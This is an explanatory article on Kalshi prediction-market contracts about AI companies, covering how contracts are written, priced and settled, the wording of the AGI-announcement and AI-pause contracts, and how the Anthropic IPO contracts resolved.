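# Kalshi contracts on AI companies: AGI claims, stock market listings, valuations and leadership

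## How a Kalshi contract is written, priced and settled

Kalshi is a US exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The events include interest-rate decisions, hurricanes, football games and Oscar winners, and since at least 2024 they have also included events at AI companies. Traders can take positions on when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic will first sell shares to the public, what such companies are worth, who runs them, and whether one of them will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A contract's price is often read as a forecast, and as a first approximation, a price of 45 cents does mean a 45% chance. How well this holds depends on the contract's exact wording, Kalshi's powers in doubtful cases, and how long a trader's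 money stays locked up.

### Legal status and listing

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and other derivatives, regulates Kalshi as a "designated contract market", the legal category for futures exchanges. Event contracts fall under federal derivatives law because its definition of a "swap" covers payments that depend on an event with possible financial, economic or commercial consequences. In its June 2026 rule proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, the CFTC put 2025 trading on the prediction markets it supervises at more than $25 billion, which is small beside the roughly $31 trillion notional value of the whole futures market.

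The June proposal concerned contracts the CFTC may ban as contrary to the public interest, namely those involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The agency approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). On any ordinary reading, a contract on a stock market listing or a chief executive falls outside those categories.

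The CFTC also maintains that state regulators have no authority over these markets, and in October it proposed rules to codify that position, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. On 12 July 2026 Kalshi notified the CFTC of an emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain existing positions. The CFTC suspended that rule in its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) and directed Kalshi to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents. Anyone who buys a contract with years to run takes on some risk that regulation will affect the trade before it settles.

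Under CFTC Rule 40.2, Kalshi can list a new contract without the CFTC's advance approval by filing the terms and certifying that they comply with the law. Many filings are templates with blanks. In November 2024, Kalshi amended a long list of its contracts, including ones on whether OpenAI would change its chief executive by a date to be filled in, which organization would have the top-ranked language model, and whether Elon Musk would win his lawsuit against OpenAI (Kalshi, 2024).

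### The parts of a contract

The terms of each Kalshi contract follow the same order, and version 1.15 of Kalshi's rulebook, dated 17 January 2025, defines their parts (Kalshi, 2025). A contract might cover, for example, whether a company will go public by 31 December.

The underlying is what the contract tracks, here the company's public offering. The source agency is the body or publication whose statement Kalshi uses to decide what happened. The payout criterion is the clause that defines which outcomes pay the Yes side, and most of the difficulty in these contracts comes from it. "Going public" could mean filing with the securities regulator, pricing the shares, or starting to trade on an exchange, and these steps may be weeks apart. Two contracts with the same headline can pay differently because their criteria refer to different events.

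Expiration is the moment when Kalshi checks the result. In one set of standard terms, Kalshi fixed it at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time and defined the result as the underlying "as documented by the Source Agency" at that time. A trader is betting on what the source has published by the deadline, which may lag behind events. Rule 7.2 lets Kalshi move expiration earlier if the event happens early, so a Yes holder need not wait for the final date. After expiration, Kalshi decides the outcome and pays the winning side one dollar per contract. Under the uniform terms in Kalshi's *Fractional Shares* (2026), the exchange posts the outcome by 11:59 p.m. on the day it decides.

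No trader borrows to take a position. If Yes trades at 45 cents, the buyer of Yes puts up 45 cents and the person on the other side, who in effect buys No, puts up 55. A clearing house acts as seller to one and buyer to the other. Because the two sides put up the full dollar at the start, there is no danger that the loser cannot pay, but both have cash tied up until they sell or the contract settles.

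### When the outcome is unclear

Three rules give Kalshi wide discretion. Rule 7.1 lets it start an outcome review before settlement whenever it chooses. A committee of Kalshi's board then has 24 hours to review the evidence and make a final decision. The full board can overrule its other committees but not this one.

Under Rule 7.2, Kalshi may replace a source agency that becomes unavailable or changes significantly, and it may alter the associated terms after trading has begun. The replacement must be "objective and verifiable", and Kalshi must announce it. Kalshi may also move the expiration date if data arrive late or the event is rescheduled.

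Under Rule 6.3, if nobody can determine whether the payout criterion was met, Kalshi may pay both sides at the last traded price. For example, if Yes last traded at 10 cents, Yes holders get 10 cents and No holders get 90. If there is no last price, or Kalshi considers it unfair, the outcome committee allocates the money. This rule matters most for contracts on AGI, because there is no agreed test for it.

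These rule numbers still hold in Kalshi's 2026 filings, although the numbering in chapter 5, on trading conduct, has changed. For instance, the rule on trade cancellations had moved from 5.10 to 5.11 by the time of Kalshi's *Trade Cancellation Rule Update* (2025).

Kalshi's use of the last-price method led to a dispute in early 2026. The exchange had listed a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date. When his death was reported on 28 February, many traders expected Yes to pay in full. Kalshi paused the market and settled at the last price before the death, citing an exception in the contract's terms. Trading volume was about $21.7 million, according to Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Kalshi's chief executive said the exchange had refunded all fees and net losses, but some traders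 disputed this. PredictIt, another prediction market, paid Yes on a similar question because its wording counted death as leaving office.

On 2 March Kalshi filed an amendment that added the practice to Rule 6.3 for any contract whose primary subject is a person who dies before expiration. The amendment would seem to cover a contract on whether a named chief executive of an AI company leaves the post.

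### From price to probability

A Yes contract bought at 45 cents returns a dollar if the event happens. If the event has a 45% chance, the average return is 45 cents and the buyer breaks even. Someone who thinks the chance is higher should buy, and someone who thinks it is lower should sell. In the basic argument, their trades push the price towards a level that balances the two views, and that price is the implied probability.

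A contract's price need not match the average trader's belief about how likely the event is. The economist Charles Manski showed that when traders differ in their beliefs or their appetite for risk, the price is not enough to determine their average belief. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites this result alongside other work on the question.

If the best bid is 38 cents and the best ask is 52, the spread shows only that nobody is offering to trade between those prices, not that the market has settled on 45%. The last trade may be more misleading still, since it could be days old and predate important news, or it could be a mistake. Under the January 2025 rules, Kalshi let a trade stand if it fell within 20 cents of the exchange's own estimate of fair value, so a badly mispriced trade can remain in the record. Kalshi's platform shows the current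 bid and ask, the volume, the open interest (the number of contracts still held and not yet settled) and several levels of waiting orders, which are a better guide than a single headline number.

Low open interest makes all of this worse, because a few hundred dollars may move the price and traders have little to gain by correcting it. Kalshi's oversight of large positions may also hold back a trader who sees an error. In the November 2024 filing, the contract on OpenAI's chief executive had an accountability level of 25,000 contracts per member, or $11,250 at 45 cents each. Above that level, Kalshi can ask the trader for information and tell them to stop adding to the position or reduce it.

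Fees widen the gap between a contract's price and the probability traders assign to the event. If the fee is one cent per contract, a buyer of Yes at 45 cents can expect a profit only if the chance of Yes is above 46%, and a buyer of No at 55 cents only if it is below 44%. Prices also usually move in whole cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance cannot trade below one cent, which implies a 1% chance.

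For contracts that run for years, the largest distortion comes from the interest traders give up while they wait for the payout. Suppose a contract trades at 45 cents and pays out in three and a half years, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere at no risk. The 45 cents would grow to 51.6 cents in that time (a factor of 1.04^3.5, or about 1.147), so buying Yes makes sense only if the chance of the event is above 51.6%. The 55 cents needed to buy No would grow to 63.1 cents, so buying No makes sense only if the chance of No is above 63.1%, or the chance of Yes is below 36.9%.

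| Position | Worth buying, with no interest on the position, if the chance of Yes is | Worth buying, with 4% interest on the position, if the chance of Yes is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes at 45 cents | above 51.6% | above 45% |
| No at 55 cents | below 36.9% | below 45% |

Without interest, a price of 45 cents is compatible with any belief from about 37% to 52%, and people whose beliefs fall within that range have no reason to trade. Adjusting the market's forecast up to 51.6% would account only for the buyer's cost. If the exchange pays 4% on the money behind both positions, the range disappears and a price of 45 cents again implies a probability of 45%.

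Early settlement lowers the break-even chance for a Yes buyer. If the event would typically come halfway through the period, a Yes buyer who wins waits only 21 months, and the break-even chance falls from 51.6% to about 48.2%. A No buyer still has to hold the contract until the end of the period.

The prices of long-dated contracts are most misleading for unlikely events. A trader who is certain that an event will not happen within three and a half years could buy No and collect a dollar at the end, but at 4% a year that dollar is worth only about 87 cents today. Once Yes falls below roughly 13 cents, No costs more than that, and the trader would do better to earn 4% elsewhere unless they expect to sell at a profit sooner. A long-dated contract may therefore trade at 10 cents even though hardly anyone in the market expects the event to happen.

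Interest payments therefore matter, but Rule 8.1 of the January 2025 rulebook does not guarantee them. Under the rule, the clearing house "may pay interest" at a floating rate on funds above an amount it sets. The rule sets no rate and does not mention open positions separately. A trader who receives 4% today cannot count on it for the life of a contract that ends in 2030.

### How well prices have matched outcomes

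Forecasts are usually tested for calibration, which means that about a fifth of all contracts trading at 20 cents should pay out. The best-known failure of calibration is the favourite-longshot bias, in which people pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Mukhtar Ali documented it in 1977 using more than 20,000 horse races. If events priced at 5 cents happen only 3% of the time, the gap looks small on a chart, but buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

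Kalshi's sports markets have given researchers the most data. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analysed 23 million trades on which team would win in major-league games and fitted a separate calibration model to each stretch of time before expiry. Prices matched outcomes almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but departed from them sharply near expiry. Moshrefi also found that bundles of bets on several games cost more than the prices of the separate bets justified, and that the excess grew with the number of games.

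The CFTC's June proposal cited Diercks, Katz and Wright's *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, for the view that Kalshi prices may capture the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or conventional derivatives do. The paper covers a different group of contracts, those on macroeconomic events, for which official agencies publish figures on a schedule.

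Neither study covers company announcements or technology, and there is good reason not to apply their results to those subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi with its rival Polymarket by subject, time to settlement and trade size, and warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades went with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to the middle of the scale, so large trades do not necessarily reflect better information. Accurate prices on football, where thousands of similar games settle within hours, are weak evidence that prices will be accurate for a one-off contract on a company's plans several years away.

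### Trading on inside knowledge

Some people already know the outcome of a company contract. Kalshi's *Insider Trading* lists three groups barred from a market: people with access to material non-public information, employees and affiliates of the source agency, and anyone with direct or indirect influence on the outcome. On its face, this excludes an OpenAI engineer who knows a launch date, a banker working on Anthropic's listing, and a director who will vote on whether a chief executive stays.

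Federal law is narrower than Kalshi's own rule. CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and deception but creates no general duty to disclose information. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on confidential information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who trades on an employer's secrets could well be breaking the law. Someone who overhears the same secrets on a train might not be, though Kalshi's rule could still apply.

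Kalshi has enforced its rules against individuals. The first *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) cited the ban on insiders, now Rule 5.17(y), in a case against an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast. Another *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) cited Rule 5.17(z), which covers people who can influence the result, in a case against a man who was one of the possible answers in a market on who would run for public office. The CFTC then issued an advisory saying it would also pursue such conduct where appropriate, according to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). In June 2026 Kalshi said it would require users to verify their employer before trading in certain markets, according to Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets*.

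The documented cases at AI companies point to Polymarket rather than Kalshi. OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its applications chief Fidji Simo, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired, adds that OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades. US authorities charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

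Insider bans make the market fairer, but when they work, they also exclude the people who know most about OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans, so the price reflects what outsiders can piece together. If insiders trade anyway, a sudden price move may reflect real information, but an outside observer can't easily tell it from a move caused by a rumour.

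## Contracts on what a company announces: AGI and pauses in development

Kalshi certified its contract on OpenAI and AGI on 5 January 2024. The title in the CFTC's record, *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024), is accurate, since the contract concerns a claim. Traders see a different title, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, prints the rule under that title. Yes wins if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and the only source agency is OpenAI.

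The two titles describe different events. AGI might exist, a company might believe it has built AGI, an executive might say so, and the company might announce it, and any of these can happen without the others. The contract would resolve to Yes if OpenAI announced AGI on the strength of a system that few researchers found convincing, but to No if it built a system that most researchers called AGI and did not announce it. This wording spares Kalshi from having to judge whether a machine counts as AGI.

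The drawback is that the price is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Suppose the contract trades at 44 cents. If OpenAI would announce AGI 60% of the time when it had it and 20% of the time when it did not, the implied chance of AGI is 60%, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. If those figures were 90% and 30%, the same price would imply a chance of only about 23%. A reader needs a view on how OpenAI decides what to announce before turning the price into a forecast of AGI.

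Kalshi has settled two of these contracts, for 2024 and 2025, and both paid No, according to the market-tracking site Octagon AI.

### The contract on any company

A second contract covers all companies and has much longer rules, which Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives in full. A public or private company must "officially" announce, after the market opens, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Claims to an "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system do not count. A chief executive who says "our model is AGI-level" therefore does not settle the contract, even if they mean that the company has reached AGI.

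The list of sources is longer too. It includes the company, the SEC's database of filings and 19 news organizations, among them Reuters, Bloomberg and Axios.

A private company qualifies under the rules if its identity is verifiable and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its funding, valuation or profile. Hundreds of start-ups would probably qualify. The announcement does not have to define AGI or include any evidence, so a small company seeking attention could settle the contract with a press release. The later the deadline, the more the price depends on whether any one company will be tempted to make the claim.

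### Executives who say AGI is here

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come close to claiming AGI more than once. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts that he said in a Forbes profile "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". If Kalshi had paid Yes on the Forbes quotation, it would have paid on a claim that Altman then withdrew. Windows Central reported another remark by Altman, that AGI might already have "whooshed by".

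The hardest case came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters at the launch briefing that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there."

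Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI itself "isn't officially calling Astra AGI". OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by presenting the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world and reporting a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

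For the OpenAI contract, No seems the better reading, because Brockman expressed a personal belief that listeners are free to reject, which is an odd sort of announcement. There is still a respectable argument for Yes. Brockman is the company's president and was speaking about its product at its own press briefing, the rule does not require a written statement, and the Axios headline attributes the welcome to OpenAI. The case for No is stronger under the any-company rules, because "I think we're there" does not mention AGI and "Welcome to the AGI era" does not say who achieved it.

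Polymarket has a contract on the same question with looser wording. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rule, which is satisfied if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces that it has created AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI or that representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. Brockman is plainly an official representative, so the only question is whether his remarks amounted to an announcement. Kalshi decides doubtful cases itself, whereas Polymarket uses UMA's "optimistic oracle", in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it.

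An earlier play-money market, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, also counted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". The table applies each wording to the September remarks, even though the play-money market had already closed.

| Market | Who has to speak | What they have to say | Likely result for Brockman's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI | That it has attained AGI | No, with some room for argument |
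| Kalshi, any company | A company, officially | Explicitly, that it has achieved AGI | No |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative | That it has created AGI | Open to dispute |
| Play-money market | OpenAI or a top executive | That it has achieved AGI | Yes |

No settlement or clarification by Kalshi or Polymarket in response to the launch has come to light.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X: "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team." *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) gives the full post, which also advertises the Nvidia chips used to train Astra. This case is easier because only an announcement by OpenAI counts for the OpenAI contract, and a company that credits another with AGI has not announced its own. The next day, Talk 650 KSTE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026)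 noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the claim.

Huang's earlier remarks are a harder case for the any-company contract. In March, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman "we've achieved AGI". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) contrasted the remark with research papers that reached the opposite conclusion. Taken literally, the remark used almost the exact words in the rule, and Huang heads a public company. But "we" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity, and a podcast is an unusual place for an official announcement. Kalshi did not pay out, and the contract was trading in June. *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (PredictMarketCap, 2026) still showed an announcement before 2031 at 62% on 28 March.

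Then, on Nvidia's 26 August earnings call, Huang said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", according to Duprey. An earnings call is far more official than a podcast. The words "for many tasks" probably keep the statement from resolving the contract to Yes, since AGI is supposed to be general. Without them, Kalshi would have had to decide whom Huang meant by "we".

### Reasons to announce and reasons to keep quiet

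For years, declaring AGI would have changed OpenAI's contractual obligations to Microsoft, its largest early backer. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in the forum market *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, the board had the power to determine when the company had attained AGI, defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft had licences to OpenAI's technology, but they did not cover AGI. A declaration would therefore have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft, at the risk of a dispute with the company that supplied much of its money and computing power.

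In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. That weakened OpenAI's motive to declare early, since its word alone would no longer trigger the contractual consequences. The AGI agreement ended in April 2026, according to *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026).

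None of this changed what Kalshi's contract required. One commenter on the 2025 play-money market argued for No because OpenAI reportedly had to earn $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Another replied that the company only had to claim it. The first commenter had a point about OpenAI's incentives, but the second was right about the rule. An announcement would have counted even if the panel had not yet verified it or had rejected it.

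With the clause gone, the remaining motives for announcing AGI are mostly commercial. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. At the time, investors valued the company at more than $852 billion and it was preparing an IPO. TechSpot's headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests that Nvidia's motive is chip sales.

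The stock market's reaction to the September declarations was mixed. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI companies, rose 15% on the first trading day after Huang's post, while Nvidia's fell 2%. An analyst quoted in the article attributed the gains to the quality of Astra, which put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year.

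There are also good reasons not to announce AGI. Shortly before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, according to Information Age. OpenAI has used at least two definitions, one about economically valuable work and one about systems "generally smarter than humans", and critics could hold it to either. A company about to sell shares to the public also has to be careful with claims it cannot prove, because disappointed investors may sue. Brockman's approach brings most of the publicity of an announcement with little of the risk. If other executives copy it, the Kalshi contracts could stay open long after much of the industry has started talking as if AGI were here.

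### What the prices implied

In late 2025 Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026 at 11% to 15%, The Information reported. Solflare's 3 April 2026 copy of the Kalshi contract showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. By mid-June the figures on Kalshi were 5%, 29% and 45%.

Each later deadline includes the earlier ones, so subtraction gives the chance for each period. In April, for example, the chance of an announcement during 2027 was 26 − 15 = 11%.

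| OpenAI announces AGI | 3 April 2026 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the rest of 2026 | 15% | 5% |
| In 2027 | 11% | 24% |
| In 2028 or 2029 | 18% | 16% |
| Later or never | 56% | 55% |

The long-run forecast barely moved, but the probability of an announcement in 2026 fell by about ten percentage points and the probability for 2027 rose by slightly more. Part of the fall for 2026 came from having less of the year left. If an announcement had been equally likely on every remaining day of the year, the 15% would have shrunk to about 11% by mid-June. The end of the Microsoft agreement in late April might explain the rest by weakening the motive to announce, but that should have lowered the figure for 2027 as well.

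The figure for 2027 is also peculiar compared with those for later years. If OpenAI makes no announcement by the end of 2026, the June prices imply a 25% chance that it makes one during 2027 (24 ÷ 95), but only about 12% a year in 2028 and 2029 if it still hasn't made one. Traders may have expected OpenAI to wait until it had gone public, or the price for one date may have been out of line with the others, which is common in thin markets.

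Polymarket's contract on an announcement before 2027 stood at 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket. Less than two weeks later, Kalshi's stood at 5%. The rules are a reason to expect a higher price on Polymarket, where an announcement by a representative counts. But only about $78,000 had been traded in the Polymarket contract, so the seven-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the difference in wording affected the price.

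Traders thought an AGI announcement by any company was much more likely than one by OpenAI. On 8 June Solflare showed 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. An announcement by OpenAI would normally settle this contract too, so the 26-point gap between 71% and OpenAI's 45% is roughly the chance that another company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI does not. That is plausible given how many companies qualify, but it makes the contract a poor forecast about the leading laboratories.

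Some of the displayed prices are inconsistent. At one point in June, the last trade for "before 2030" was 72 cents and the last trade for "before 2031" was 69. These can't both be correct probabilities, because any announcement before 2030 is also before 2031. If the prices had been real offers, a trader could have bought Yes on 2031 for 69 cents and No on 2030 for 28. The pair would have cost 97 cents and been certain to return at least a dollar.

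Nobody could make that trade. The bid and ask were 68 and 72 cents for "before 2030", and 69 and 73 for "before 2031". Buying Yes on 2031 cost 73 cents and buying No on 2030 cost 32 (a dollar less the 68-cent bid), so the pair cost $1.05. The last trades in the two contracts had probably happened at different times. The quotes were consistent with any chance from zero to 5% that the first announcement would come in 2030. The prices on PredictMarketCap for 28 March were also lower for the later deadline, with "before April 2028" at 51% and "before July 2028" at 48%.

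A tracking site may also report the ask price rather than the midpoint. In a snapshot from late February or early March, Octagon AI gave 48% for an OpenAI announcement before 2030, with Yes at 48 cents and No at 57. An offer of No at 57 cents is equivalent to a 43-cent bid for Yes, so the site reported the top of a range from 43 to 48 cents.

All these prices predate Astra, so they do not show how traders judged Brockman's remarks.

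Kalshi's 71% chance of an AGI announcement before 2030 need not conflict with the bond market, because Kalshi's traders are betting on what a company will say, while bond investors are betting on what AI does to the economy. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that real AGI should raise real interest rates by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. Rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they remain far below the roughly 10% that some AI executives' growth forecasts would imply. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that long-term Treasury yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

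### The contract on a pause in AI development

Kalshi has also written contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, under which Yes wins if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The source agencies are the four companies and The New York Times.

An announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November 2026 is a good test of this wording. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would continue. There is no sign that a market under the AIPAUSE terms was open that day, so what follows concerns only how the terms would apply.

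The news clearly meets most of the criterion. It came from Anthropic, which is a source agency. Alignment work is a safety reason on any ordinary reading, and the terms require neither an accident nor a minimum length. Smaller projects continued, but the terms allow a pause to be limited to models "above a certain parameter count" (roughly, size).

An announced six-week delay for stated safety reasons looks like a pause in development, so Yes has the better case. The criterion covers development as well as training, and development of a model begins well before pretraining. A No holder could dispute the word "paused", arguing that Anthropic cannot pause a training run it has not started and that companies reschedule training runs all the time.

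OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model to add safety testing after it found that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in its safety framework, according to Axios. Holding back a finished model is not a pause in developing or training one, unless OpenAI also stopped some of that work in the meantime.

The clause on "any other AI research" is so broad that a laboratory could satisfy it by suspending one risky experiment for a week. A high price on this contract would therefore be weak evidence that traders expected a general halt to AI development.

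## Contracts on when OpenAI and Anthropic go public

A stock market listing is better documented than a claim about AGI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes its decisions, the company announces a share price, and the exchange records the first trade. A contract on an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, must still specify which step counts, and Kalshi chose an early step while Polymarket chose a late one.

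### What counts as a confirmed IPO

The terms come from a template, "Will <company> confirm an IPO before <date>?", which the exchange certified on 25 July 2025 in Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2025). A company has confirmed an IPO if any one of three things happens after the contract opens and before the deadline:

- The SEC declares the company's Form S-1 effective. The S-1 is the registration statement for the offering, and the company cannot sell the shares until the SEC takes this step. Approval by another country's securities regulator also counts if it is public.
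- The company prices the IPO, meaning that a press release or an SEC filing gives the final number of shares and the offering price.
- A stock exchange assigns the company a ticker symbol and announces that it has approved the company for an initial listing.

The outcome depends on when the company confirms its IPO, not on when the IPO takes place. If a company priced its shares on 30 October and they began trading on 2 November, a contract with the deadline "before 1 November" would pay Yes. It would apparently pay Yes even if the sale then fell through, since the terms require only that the company has confirmed it will hold an IPO.

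Kalshi ranks the SEC first among its source agencies, followed by the company, the exchange where it plans to list, and eight news organizations. If Bloomberg reported that an S-1 was effective and the SEC's records showed otherwise, Kalshi would go by the SEC's records. The contract can expire up to a week after the deadline, which leaves time for a document that appears late.

An S-1 filing counts only with one of the three confirming steps. Kalshi excludes direct listings, in which existing shares start trading but the company sells no new ones. It also excludes mergers with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that lists first and then combines with a private business. A company could therefore be trading on Nasdaq even though the contract on its IPO resolved to No.

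According to the copy of the rule in Orrery's *Anthropic IPO by __?*, Polymarket's test is whether the shares are "listed on a public securities exchange and open for trading" by the deadline. That wording seems to include a direct listing. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open explicitly counts an IPO, a direct listing or a SPAC merger in its question *Will shares of Anthropic trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025).

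### Anthropic's path through the rules

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kalshi's test | Polymarket's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft S-1 | Not met | Not met |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly and proposes the ticker ANT | Not met | Not met |
| 18 November | The SEC declares the S-1 effective and Anthropic prices the shares at $83 | Met | Not met |
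| 19 November | The shares start trading on Nasdaq | Already met | Met |

The first step, submitting a draft S-1, was easy to judge. Anthropic (2026) said the submission gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. Kalshi's terms give almost exactly this situation, a draft S-1 with no further action by the regulator, as an example that resolves to No.

The public filing on 26 October was harder to judge, because it included a ticker and came less than a week before one of Kalshi's deadlines. The full terms require the exchange to assign the ticker and announce that it has approved the listing, so a ticker that a company proposes in its own filing is not enough. But traders may have seen only the summary in Solflare's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?*, where the third test is that an exchange "has assigned a ticker". A holder of Yes on "before 1 November"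 could have argued that Nasdaq must have reserved ANT for Anthropic before the company printed it in a prospectus.

Kalshi's treatment of SpaceX, which listed in June, counts against that argument. SpaceX's public S-1 of 20 May confirmed its ticker, SPCX, but Kalshi's contract was still trading in June. Traders don't seem to have expected the ticker to count in Anthropic's case either. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported on 27 October that, for much of the month, the contract had implied little chance of a confirmation.

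On 18 November Anthropic passed two of the tests within hours. Anthropic (2026) gave the price and the number of shares, 980 million, in its pricing statement, and noted that the SEC had declared the registration effective the same day. A company normally waits for that declaration before setting a price, so the declaration was probably the first event to meet Kalshi's criterion. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78, Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* on the morning of the first trade. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed and that the underwriters had bought another 147 million shares.

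No known public record shows which day Kalshi paid out. The terms require settlement by the day after expiration unless the outcome is under review. If Kalshi brought expiration forward to the morning of 19 November, it had until the end of 20 November to pay.

The day between confirmation and trading made no difference to Kalshi's contracts, which had monthly deadlines. It mattered on Polymarket, which had a separate contract for almost every working day that week. Under Polymarket's rule, the "by 18 November" contract resolved No and the "by 19 November" contract resolved Yes. A Kalshi contract with an 18 November deadline would have resolved Yes.

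### How the forecasts for Anthropic fared

Kalshi's traders expected Anthropic to move toward going public faster than it did. Kalshi wrote in its 5 June newsletter that most traders expected an announcement before 1 November and some before September. The table shows mid-June prices, except for the year-end price, which is from 24 June. The squared error is the difference between the price and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), multiplied by itself. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

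| Anthropic confirms an IPO before | Kalshi price, June 2026 | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | 26% | No | 0.068 |
| 1 October 2026 | 60% | No | 0.360 |
| 1 November 2026 | 86% | No | 0.740 |
| 1 January 2027 | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |

The average is 0.295, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the 1 November contract, whose deadline Anthropic missed by less than three weeks.

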